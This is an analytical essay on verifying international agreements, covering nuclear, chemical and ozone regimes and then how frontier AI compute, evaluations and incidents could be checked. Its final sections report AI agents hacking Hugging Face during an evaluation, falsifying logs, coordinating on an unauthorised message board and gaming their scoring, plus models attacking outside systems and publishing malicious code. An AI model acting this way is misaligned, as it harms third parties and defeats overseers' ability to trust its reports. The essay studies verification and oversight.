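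The North Korean case is good evidence for an early outside check. Within months of their first visit, inspectors found a discrepancy that a review meeting was unlikely to reveal. An earlier check would have been better still, because the country separated the plutonium during the years of delay.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

Baker finds that the old safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear sites, though the weapons programmes involved were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a bomb. Iraq's near success persuaded governments to strengthen the system. They first required states to submit the designs of new facilities earlier. States had needed to give the IAEA a design only about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Under the rule introduced in the 1990s, they must do so as soon as they decide to build, according to the IAEA's 2026 report on Iran, *Implementation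 of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*.

The larger change was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which each state can choose whether to accept. A state that accepts it must also describe every building on its nuclear sites and activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium). Inspectors can visit further locations at 24 hours' notice. They can visit other buildings on a site they are already inspecting at two hours' notice, which would have let them enter the neighboring buildings at Tuwaitha. They can also wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium.

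The IAEA still depends heavily on tips to find secret sites far from declared ones. Baker describes how national intelligence agencies voluntarily pass it information, which inspectors can then investigate. This reliance makes the IAEA less independent than it seems, because a government may share only what suits it.

Baker knows of no major failure of safeguards that included the Additional Protocol. That record is encouraging but hard to interpret, because very few states under the protocol are known to have attempted a serious violation. States that intend to cheat also have a reason not to accept the protocol.

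### Has the NPT itself slowed the spread of nuclear weapons?

Supporters of the treaty point to its record. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, only North Korea has ever withdrawn, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. Supporters argue that the treaty makes cheating less attractive by reducing uncertainty about other states' actions, and that domestic politics also helps keep governments compliant. But most members never wanted a bomb, so their compliance is weak evidence that the treaty works.

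The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. They used each country's record of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to join the NPT, then compared members with similarly inclined non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and Fuhrmann and Lupu concluded that the treaty had played an important part in limiting the spread of these weapons.

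CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* casts doubt on whether any such comparison can succeed. It reports that thirteen quantitative studies have reached varying results. The basic difficulty is that nobody can be sure what type of state is joining the treaty. Some want to reassure their neighbours, for example, while others may plan to cheat. CSIS therefore considers the question what econometricians call "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that nobody can separate the effect of membership from the effects of other causes.

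This objection is strong. A government's willingness to sign treaties on trade or human rights may reveal little about whether its generals want a bomb, and so few countries have tried to build one that a handful of cases can decide the result. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate is still better evidence than a simple comparison of members and non-members. But it is weak evidence about outside monitoring, because membership combines monitoring with a public promise and easier access to nuclear technology.

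### How the Iran deal divided the work

In 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities. IAEA inspectors then confirmed breaches of Iran's safeguards agreement, and the Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The pressure eventually led to the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The other participants were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union.

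Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent, power reactors typically use 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons use about 90 per cent. The deal capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67 per cent and its stock of enriched uranium at 202.8 kilograms. The IAEA measured both and monitored uranium mills and the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol.

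A Joint Commission of the eight participants, which met at least every three months, handled disputes and questions of interpretation. If the IAEA wanted to visit an undeclared site, it had 14 days to reach an arrangement with Iran. If they failed, the commission had seven days to decide what Iran should do, if necessary by five votes out of eight, and Iran then had three days to comply. The United States, the three European countries and the EU had five votes between them, so Iran, Russia and China could not block a visit even if they voted together. These 24 days were long enough to hide papers or a small laboratory, but probably too short to remove every trace of work with uranium.

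The IAEA and the commission could also deal with small problems before they became large ones. In 2016, the IAEA twice reported that Iran had more than its limit of 130 tonnes of heavy water, a liquid used in some reactors that can produce plutonium. The excess was under one tonne each time, and Iran shipped the surplus abroad. The commission also settled how to count enriched uranium stuck in the pipework of a processing plant. The parties could rely on the IAEA's measurements instead of arguing about how much material there was, and the commission decided what the deal meant so that the IAEA didn't have to.

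Before the deal took effect, Iran shipped more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched material to Russia. The table shows what happened to the stock afterwards.

| Date | Enriched uranium (kg) | Highest level of enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 96.7 | 3.67% |
| May 2018, when the United States withdrew | 123.9 | 3.67% |
| May 2019 | 174.1 | 3.67% |
| 13 June 2025 | 9,874.9 | 60% |
| November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

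The United States left the deal even though the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to the nuclear limits. The Trump administration objected mainly to what the deal did not cover, including Iran's missiles and its role in regional conflicts. Better inspection could not have resolved that objection. The remaining participants kept meeting in the commission, but they could not offset the renewed American sanctions.

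Iran stayed within the limit on its stock for another year and exceeded it in July 2019. It started enriching uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April. Reaching 60 per cent takes most of the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA detected these steps, and Iran announced many of them itself. Iran stopped complying because it no longer received what it had bargained for.

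Iran's total stock of enriched uranium was an imperfect measure of how far its enrichment had advanced. In one quarter, a reviewer who looked only at the total would have recorded an improvement, even though Iran had enriched some of its uranium further. Punja reports in *IAEA again highlights Iranian nuclear concerns* that the total fell by 799.7 kilograms, to 2,441.3 kilograms, because Iran had used uranium enriched up to 2 per cent to make uranium enriched up to 5 per cent.

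### Losing track of the stock in Iran

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment installed under the deal. As a result, the IAEA (2025) lost "continuity of knowledge" about centrifuges and their parts and does not expect to recover it. An inspector who knows what was in a store last month and finds the seal on the door unbroken only has to check what has changed. After a long gap, the inspector has to count everything again and has no good way to count what may have been moved elsewhere.

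Iran and the IAEA also had an older dispute over uranium traces the agency had found at sites Iran had never declared. After years of unsatisfactory answers from Iran, the IAEA's Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

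Inspectors regained a little access, then lost it again. In September 2025, the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections. By November, inspectors had visited some of the 13 facilities unaffected by the attacks but none of the seven affected ones, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution demanding information. American and Israeli forces attacked again on 28 February 2026.

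Inspectors then gained access only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in early June and again in mid-September. Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent, is not the main concern. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent when the first attacks began, of which inspectors had physically verified 432.9 kilograms. With further enrichment, that stockpile would be enough for about ten weapons. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but by November 2026 its inspectors had not seen it for about seventeen months.

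The IAEA still has satellite pictures. In February 2026, it told Iran that they showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but the pictures do not show what the vehicles carry. Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it the following day. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency therefore cannot tell whether Iran has diverted any nuclear material.

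Iran has a serious reason to object, because an exact account of where its uranium is would help anyone planning another strike as well as inspectors. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that states will refuse inspection in this situation. In November 2026, Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). It also asked for assurances that information about its programme would remain confidential. The IAEA replies that Iran cannot suspend its obligations under any circumstances.

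Other governments acted slowly. IAEA inspectors gather the evidence, but the Board of 35 governments decides whether a state is in breach and whether to report it to the Security Council. The Board put off reporting Iran at meeting after meeting to give it time to cooperate. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, concedes that waiting did not improve Iran's conduct. On 9 September 2026, nearly fifteen months after finding Iran in breach, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report it.

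Russia and China voted against, and both can veto measures in the Security Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the vote "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that access had not improved by 19 November, when the four Western governments again accused Iran of "stonewalling".

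The negotiators of the 2015 deal had foreseen the veto problem. Any participant could complain to the Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto would bring them back. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. The clause got round the veto but did not restore inspectors' access, perhaps because Iran was already under heavy American sanctions and had just been bombed, so it had less to lose.

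### Destroying declared chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and requires its members to destroy their chemical weapons under monitoring by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Eight states declared stocks totalling about 72,300 tonnes. Inspectors stayed at the destruction plants while the plants operated, and the United States destroyed the last declared weapons in July 2023.

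The United States and Russia both missed the final deadline of 2012, Russia by five years and the United States by eleven. The other parties required plans and progress reports from them rather than imposing penalties. This suited a delay caused mainly by cost, safety rules and local opposition to the plants. The inspectors deserve only part of the credit for the destruction of the stockpiles, because the US Congress had ordered most of the American stock destroyed in 1985, long before the convention. But their presence did allow other states to believe that the destruction had happened.

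But inspectors could confirm only that states had destroyed what they had declared. In 2018, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent from a family that Russia had never declared. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

### Syria and the question of who did it

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries helped to remove and destroy them during a civil war. The threat of force and a joint American-Russian plan brought about this large change in conduct. The OPCW made it possible to carry out the plan and check the results.

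Syria's declaration was incomplete. OPCW experts found traces of undeclared chemicals and gaps in the records, and Syria amended its account many times over the following decade without resolving most of their questions. Chemical attacks also continued. OPCW investigators established that someone had used sarin or a similar agent in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and they documented several attacks with chlorine, which Syria could legally keep because it has many civilian uses.

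These investigators had no authority to name the attacker. A separate body set up by the Security Council did, and it blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including Khan Shaykhun, and the Islamic State group for others. Russia, Syria's ally, disputed the body's methods and vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018, the convention's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW assign responsibility itself, and in 2020 its new team found that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks. Moving the decision to a body without a veto kept Russia from blocking findings, but the penalty for using nerve agents was mild. In 2021, the members suspended Syria's voting rights in the organisation.

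Inspectors gained much better access only after rebels overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024. The new authorities invited them in, and the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been linked to chemical weapons. The OPCW's earlier work was still valuable because inspectors knew from it what to look for.

### The inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, at very short notice. No state has requested one in the convention's almost thirty years, though the procedure seems well suited to a case like Syria. The state under suspicion cannot refuse an inspection, but it can shield secrets unrelated to the convention. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members, or 31 governments, vote against it within twelve hours.

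Leklem and Maheshwari's explanation, that states do not challenge a violator with a powerful protector, fits Syria but does not explain why nobody has challenged a weaker state. One likely reason is that an inspection that finds nothing can leave the accuser worse off. If a government is 80 per cent sure that another is cheating, and an inspection would find proof of actual cheating half the time, there is a 60 per cent chance that the inspection would find nothing. There would still be a two-thirds chance that the suspect was cheating, but it could now claim that inspectors had cleared it. The accuser might also have to reveal its intelligence sources and face a challenge in return.

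The right to request an inspection may deter some violations even though nobody uses it, since a government that cheats cannot be sure others will never use it. Nobody can observe this effect, and it presumably weakens each time a provocation passes without a request. Routine inspections avoid the problem because no government has to make an accusation.

### CFC-11: measuring the air

The Montreal Protocol required every country to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam, by 2010. Scientists from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and an international network called AGAGE measure the gas in the air at remote stations around the world. No agency inspects factories for it.

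Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys roughly 2 per cent of the world's CFC-11 each year, so the concentration would fall by about that much if emissions stopped. Before 2012 it fell by a little under 1 per cent a year, because old foam and refrigerators were still leaking. By 2015–2017 the decline had slowed to about half that rate. In 2018, after allowing for changes in air circulation, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues concluded that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, since 2012. Countries were reporting almost no production, so someone was probably making the gas illegally.

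A rise in the global average does not show where the gas comes from. In 2019, a team led by Matthew Rigby used stations in South Korea and Japan, where concentrations jumped when the wind blew from certain parts of China. They ran models of the wind backwards and traced an increase in emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The rest may have come from regions that no station covered well. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a private campaign group, had also interviewed Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas.

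| Period | Global emissions (tonnes a year) | Emissions from eastern China (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2013 | About 54,000 | About 7,000 |
| Peak years, about 2014–2017 | About 67,000 | About 13,000 to 15,000 |
| 2019 | About 52,000 | About 5,000 |

China inspected foam makers, shut down illegal production and tightened control of the chemicals used to make CFC-11. It reported finding only small quantities of CFC-11, far less than the emissions implied, but the measurements show that behaviour changed. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and eastern China accounted for more than half of the fall.

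Exposure probably contributed to the fall in CFC-11 emissions, because the fall was so fast, but other causes may have too. Emissions of two related chemicals in eastern China had declined one or two years earlier, which suggests that some illegal production stopped in 2017, before the discovery became public. China was also closing polluting factories for other reasons at the time. Its government had less to lose by complying than Iran's or Syria's, because the culprits were mostly small private firms and enforcing the ban did not threaten its security.

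### What an agency adds, and what it cannot supply

The Biological Weapons Convention has no agency to monitor compliance. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it until defectors exposed it, as Wasil and colleagues describe. Outsiders also exposed Iran's secret nuclear facilities, so an agency does not necessarily detect a hidden programme first. But once the Iranian sites were exposed, IAEA inspectors could go there, take samples and publish findings. The United States and Britain had to negotiate visits to Soviet and later Russian laboratories, and those visits broke down.

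An agency's findings are most persuasive to governments that have not already taken sides. American claims alone would probably not have won 82 votes against Syria's allies in 2018. But Russia was never going to accept the evidence, and in 2003 the United States dismissed a finding it did not like. An agency's credibility is also easy to damage. In the 1990s, American intelligence used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership, which confirmed Iraq's accusations of spying.

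Agencies are also better placed to monitor continuously. Leklem and Maheshwari find that treaties with institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as treaties under which the parties inspect each other. Two parties can also monitor each other continuously, as American inspectors did when they lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, but such access depends on the relationship between the two governments. By contrast, the IAEA went on inspecting for years after the United States left the Iran deal, because the agency's basic inspection rights came from Iran's safeguards agreement.

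Smaller states gain the most from outside monitoring, since they have few spies or satellites and good reason not to accuse a powerful neighbour on their own. Lithuania, Luxembourg and Peru were among the co-sponsors of the September 2026 resolution on Iran. They could cite the agency's reports for facts that none of them could have established independently.

As Wasil and colleagues point out, the IAEA can only inform governments that may act. Negotiators can attach consequences in advance, as they did with the snapback of sanctions on Iran and the export quotas that rewarded ILO-inspected factories in Cambodia. Access is harder to guarantee. Iraq admitted inspectors after a military defeat, Syria did so after its government fell, and Iran has refused most access despite sanctions and two bombing campaigns. Scientists could detect the CFC-11 without China's permission because the gas drifted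 across the sea to their instruments.

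## What can be checked in frontier AI, and what outside review has shown so far

Checking an agreement on frontier AI would require access to data centres and companies, and current agreements provide for very little such access. Outsiders can measure CFC-11 from abroad, but an AI model gives off nothing comparable. Satellites can photograph a large data centre and analysts can estimate its power use, but neither the images nor the estimates show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

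### What current agreements provide

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding treaty on AI. Article 24 requires each party to report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the convention. The parties review these reports jointly at a Conference of the Parties, which has no fixed schedule. Under Article 23, it meets "whenever necessary", or when the Council's Committee of Ministers or a majority of the parties asks. Article 26 also requires each party to have at least one independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The convention gives no outside agency a right to inspect.

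The reports could reveal little about frontier AI, because the convention does not cover national defence and parties may exempt activities that protect their national security. The convention also leaves out most research and development on systems not yet available for use, so a company could train and test a frontier model for months before most of the duties applied.

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents, but they have not agreed to verify anything. They held their first dialogue in September 2026 during trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit later that month, they announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which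 are nearly identical, but the White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and China "in November 2026".

The two governments later set the meeting for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It had not yet taken place when Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) appeared on 24 November. A follow-up after two months would come sooner than the first review under any of the older agreements described above, but the governments have not yet promised anything that a review could examine. Officials are also preparing the talks within the trade consultations, so a tariff dispute might interrupt them, much as Pelosi's visit to Taiwan interrupted the maritime meetings.

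The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 provides for outside checks, but it is not an agreement between states. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and that President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, and an internal team will make sure that the monitoring works. The company will also work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and a committee of its board will receive the reports.

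The accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. So it seems to leave each company to choose its own auditor, and presumably to pay for the work. Factories in Gujarat chose their own auditors, and those auditors reported false readings. The accord's auditors also check only whether a company's controls operate as intended, so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed.

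### Turning a promise into a claim

Some promises are too vague for anyone to check. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and President Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him applying this first to "any military decisions" and then only to the launch of a "major military operation". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, so no text can settle which he meant. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation within two seconds would also satisfy a promise to keep humans involved,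 though this may not be what the presidents intended.

A checkable claim has to specify what must happen, to which system and by when. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how to turn aims into such claims and distinguishes three ways of verifying them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspections and interviews fit most naturally under oversight. Cryptographic evidence about a model is a form of proof, and monitors attached to chips or data centres belong to infrastructure.

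In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors must check both that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known or hidden data centres. Before 1991, nuclear inspectors in Iraq checked only what the country had declared.

### Keeping a training run under a limit

Developers train a model by having thousands of chips adjust its internal numbers, called weights, over weeks or months. The total number of calculations, or "compute", roughly indicates how capable the model will be. An agreement could therefore forbid training runs that use more than a certain amount of compute.

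*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the operator then shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Each chip performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a run that reaches the limit takes about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year. To rule out a violation, the inspectors must verify more than about 92 per cent of those hours.

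| Chips in the data centre | Largest unverified share that rules out a violation in a year | The same, if chips can work twice as efficiently |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 79% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 7.9% | 4.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

A rough check is enough for a small data centre, but at the largest ones inspectors would have to account for nearly all the computing, and they would need to know how efficiently the chips could have run. Baker and colleagues list estimating this efficiency as an unsolved problem. The table treats each data centre separately, but a developer can spread one training run over several. Scher and Thiergart therefore think that inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small sites.

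One way to verify the register is to repeat some of the work. The operator saves the state of a training run at intervals, and the inspectors rerun randomly chosen intervals to see whether they get the same result. If 5 per cent of the entries are false, repeating 20 intervals has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one false entry, and repeating 60 has a 95 per cent chance. These figures assume that a rerun always exposes a false entry. The reruns would also require computers that both sides trust not to leak the operator's secrets, a requirement Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

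Inspectors could instead restrict what the chips can do. Training on many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chip that answers questions sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The group could still serve customers but could not efficiently take part in a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables but would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this approach especially promising and think it needs only minor changes to existing technology.

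These checks all depend on knowing where the chips are. Inspectors could immediately start visiting declared data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Later chips might report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. This reveals only a general location, which helps keep the exact site secret, but the chip must protect the key that proves its identity. Scher and Thiergart expect that tracking chips from the few factories that make them would reveal more than searching for hidden data centres.

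A limit on compute can also become less effective even if every party complies with it. As developers find more efficient methods, they can train a more capable model with the same amount of compute. Inspectors might then report full compliance for years while the danger grew.

### Testing the right model, and in time

If an agreement requires a safety evaluation, inspectors must be able to confirm that the company released the same model the evaluators tested. The evaluators can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, a short code that a program computes from all its weights. Changing even one weight changes the code. An inspector can later compute the fingerprint of the released model and check that it matches.

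Fingerprinting a file is an old and reliable technique, but it is harder to prove that the file with the right fingerprint is the one running in the data centre. Some AI chips can already run a program in a sealed area and issue a signed statement of what they ran. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of this check to be available soon, but warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a state with large resources.

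A matching fingerprint also leaves the rest of the system unchecked. Companies run a model with instructions, tools, and filters that block dangerous requests, and changing these can make the same weights much more or less dangerous. Companies also update models often, so the agreement has to define which changes require a new evaluation. Evaluating every change could delay a harmless correction by weeks, but without any new evaluations, the original would soon describe a system that nobody used any more.

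To show that a required evaluation came first, an inspector needs dated results from the evaluators and a record of when the company first deployed the model. Checking signatures and time stamps is simple, but deciding what "deployed" means is harder. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggests that the US-China dialogue should next address what developers must do before release. Bessent expects the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models "before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But a company may use a model internally for months before customers can buy it. A duty tied to public release would miss anything that went wrong in that period, and the most serious known incident of 2026 took place during a test.

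None of this shows that the evaluation was good. Scher and Thiergart note that the science of evaluation is at an early stage, so important properties of a model may be impossible to verify even when nobody disputes which model was tested. An inspector could truthfully report that a company ran the required test on the correct model and date, even if the test missed a dangerous capability.

### Reporting an incident in time

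The US-China AI incident channel raises the question of what a government must report and how fast. Public statements do not explain who will staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each country first needs a domestic rule requiring its main AI companies to report serious incidents, because a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. He says the two governments must then agree on a threshold for alerts. Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country.

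The attack on Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, shows why it matters when a reporting deadline starts. Agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, according to its own incident report, that its agents had probably been responsible. A deadline of 72 hours from the attack would have passed before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. Counting from discovery would have given it until 23 July, but such a rule favours companies that do little to look for incidents.

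Evidence of whether a company reported an incident on time would come from computer logs, staff messages, and victims. Logs alone are not enough, since the agents tried to hide what they had done by falsifying them, according to VOA, citing Reuters. Hugging Face's disclosure was more dependable, as Dai's theory would suggest, because it had suffered the harm and had a strong reason to report it. Australia likewise announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Victims' reports will work less well when an incident harms nobody outside the AI company, for example when a model deceives its developers and they notice in time.

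### How ready the methods are, and how they protect secrets

Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent layers of verification for AI projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and assess the obstacles to each.

| Layer | What it could show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | What each chip has done | Unsolved technical problems; parties may distrust the supplier |
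| Devices that record data passing between chips | Whether the data match the declared work | Suitable devices and secure computers to analyse the data |
| Power meters and other sensors, with reruns | Whether the declared work is accurate and adds up | Unsolved technical problems; secure computers for reruns |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
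| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Other parties cannot easily check it |

The last three layers could begin soonest because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that parties could evade the first three until substantial further research is done. They base these judgements on published work, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, and nobody has yet tested the layers against a government that wanted to cheat. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford, similarly finds promising approaches for many possible agreements, but these depend on further research.

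Scher and Thiergart say that whistleblowing and interviews are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less confident, and their view seems better founded, because both methods depend on whether the same employees will talk. If each method had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, and the chances were independent, the two together would have a 64 per cent chance. But both would fail in any project where nobody dares to talk, so the combined chance could be little better than 40 per cent. In the Iraqi case, these methods also worked best when a defector had already left the country.

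Scher and Thiergart argue more strongly for inspections, since most of the technical methods need years of development but inspectors with enough physical access can often do without them. An agreement could therefore begin with visits and cameras, and replace them with less intrusive devices as these became reliable. But this would require the most access at the start, when the parties trusted each other least.

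The secrets at stake include the weights, which a rival could copy and use, as well as training data and methods. A confidential evaluation would protect them roughly as follows:

1. The company and the evaluator each inspect and approve the program that will run the test.
2. The company loads its model into the sealed area of a chip, and the evaluator loads the questions. Neither can see what the other has loaded.
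3. The chip runs the test and releases only the result that both sides agreed to release, such as a score.
4. The chip signs a statement of which model and which test it ran.

The evaluator never obtains the weights, and the company cannot train its model on the evaluator's questions. But both sides still have to trust the chip, and a Chinese agency may not want to rely on a sealed area that an American company designed, or the reverse. Baker and colleagues therefore discuss separate monitoring devices that both parties examine before installation. The researchers would also keep whistleblowing narrow and private, so that an employee could report a breach to the verifiers without publishing the company's secrets.

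Releasing so little limits what outsiders can learn, because a score covers only what the evaluators thought to test. Someone generally has to read what the model did to discover anything unexpected, and that means seeing much more of the company's work.

### What outside evaluators have found

Outside evaluators have tested frontier models for several years, and their work shows what an outside agency could learn if it were given access. It is not evidence that states would comply with an agreement, because the evaluators got their access from companies, in most cases voluntarily, and no government was under inspection.

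The American and British AI safety institutes, both government bodies, tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in December 2024, though they had no power to delay the release. o1 solved 18 of 40 public hacking challenges (45 per cent), while the best earlier model they used for comparison solved 14 (35 per cent). The institutes stressed that their time and resources were limited, so the model may have been capable of more.

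A wider network of national institutes has run joint tests to develop shared testing methods. In the first test, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts examined Llama 3.1, a model anyone could download, and found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered more languages and, in 2025, AI agents. These exercises provide little evidence about whether the models were safe. They matter for an international agreement because, without shared methods, two institutes that get different scores for the same model will argue about the scores instead of the model.

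The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has tested the widest range of systems. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, it had evaluated more than 30 and had bypassed the safeguards in every system where it tested them. However, the time its experts needed had grown from about ten minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later. An agreement that required safeguards to withstand a set number of hours of expert effort would have distinguished stronger safeguards from weaker ones, whereas one that required only "effective safeguards" would have put every company in breach.

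In September 2026, the institute reported on GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable released model. According to The Next Web, the institute gave an early version of Astra hacking tasks in a simulated network. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model tampered with software that systems outside the task relied on, an attack that nobody had asked for and that a score for hacking skill would miss. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out such attacks in 6.3 per cent of runs.

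The institute had tested Astra with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests switched off. That was a sensible way to learn what the model itself would do, but it does not show how often the product customers use would behave the same way. The report came out on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began to release the model, so other governments and the public could not have used it to judge the decision to release, though OpenAI may have heard findings privately.

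### Investigating after the event

On 26 August 2026, METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation of how OpenAI's agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together in the Hugging Face attack. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation would score them, and seemed less focused on stealing the answers.

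An outside body therefore learned a good deal about a complicated event within 37 days of OpenAI's discovery that its agents were responsible. The IAEA, by comparison, spent years asking about uranium traces in Iran. But Iran had reason not to cooperate, while OpenAI had reason to once Hugging Face had made the attack public, and it published its own report on the same day. METR also had to infer the agents' motives from their written reasoning, which may not fully reflect why they acted.

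### When the test does the damage

Evaluations can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. According to Anadolu Agency, the evaluations dated back to April. One model had also published a malicious package in a public software library, and the package ran on 15 systems. Anthropic then halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

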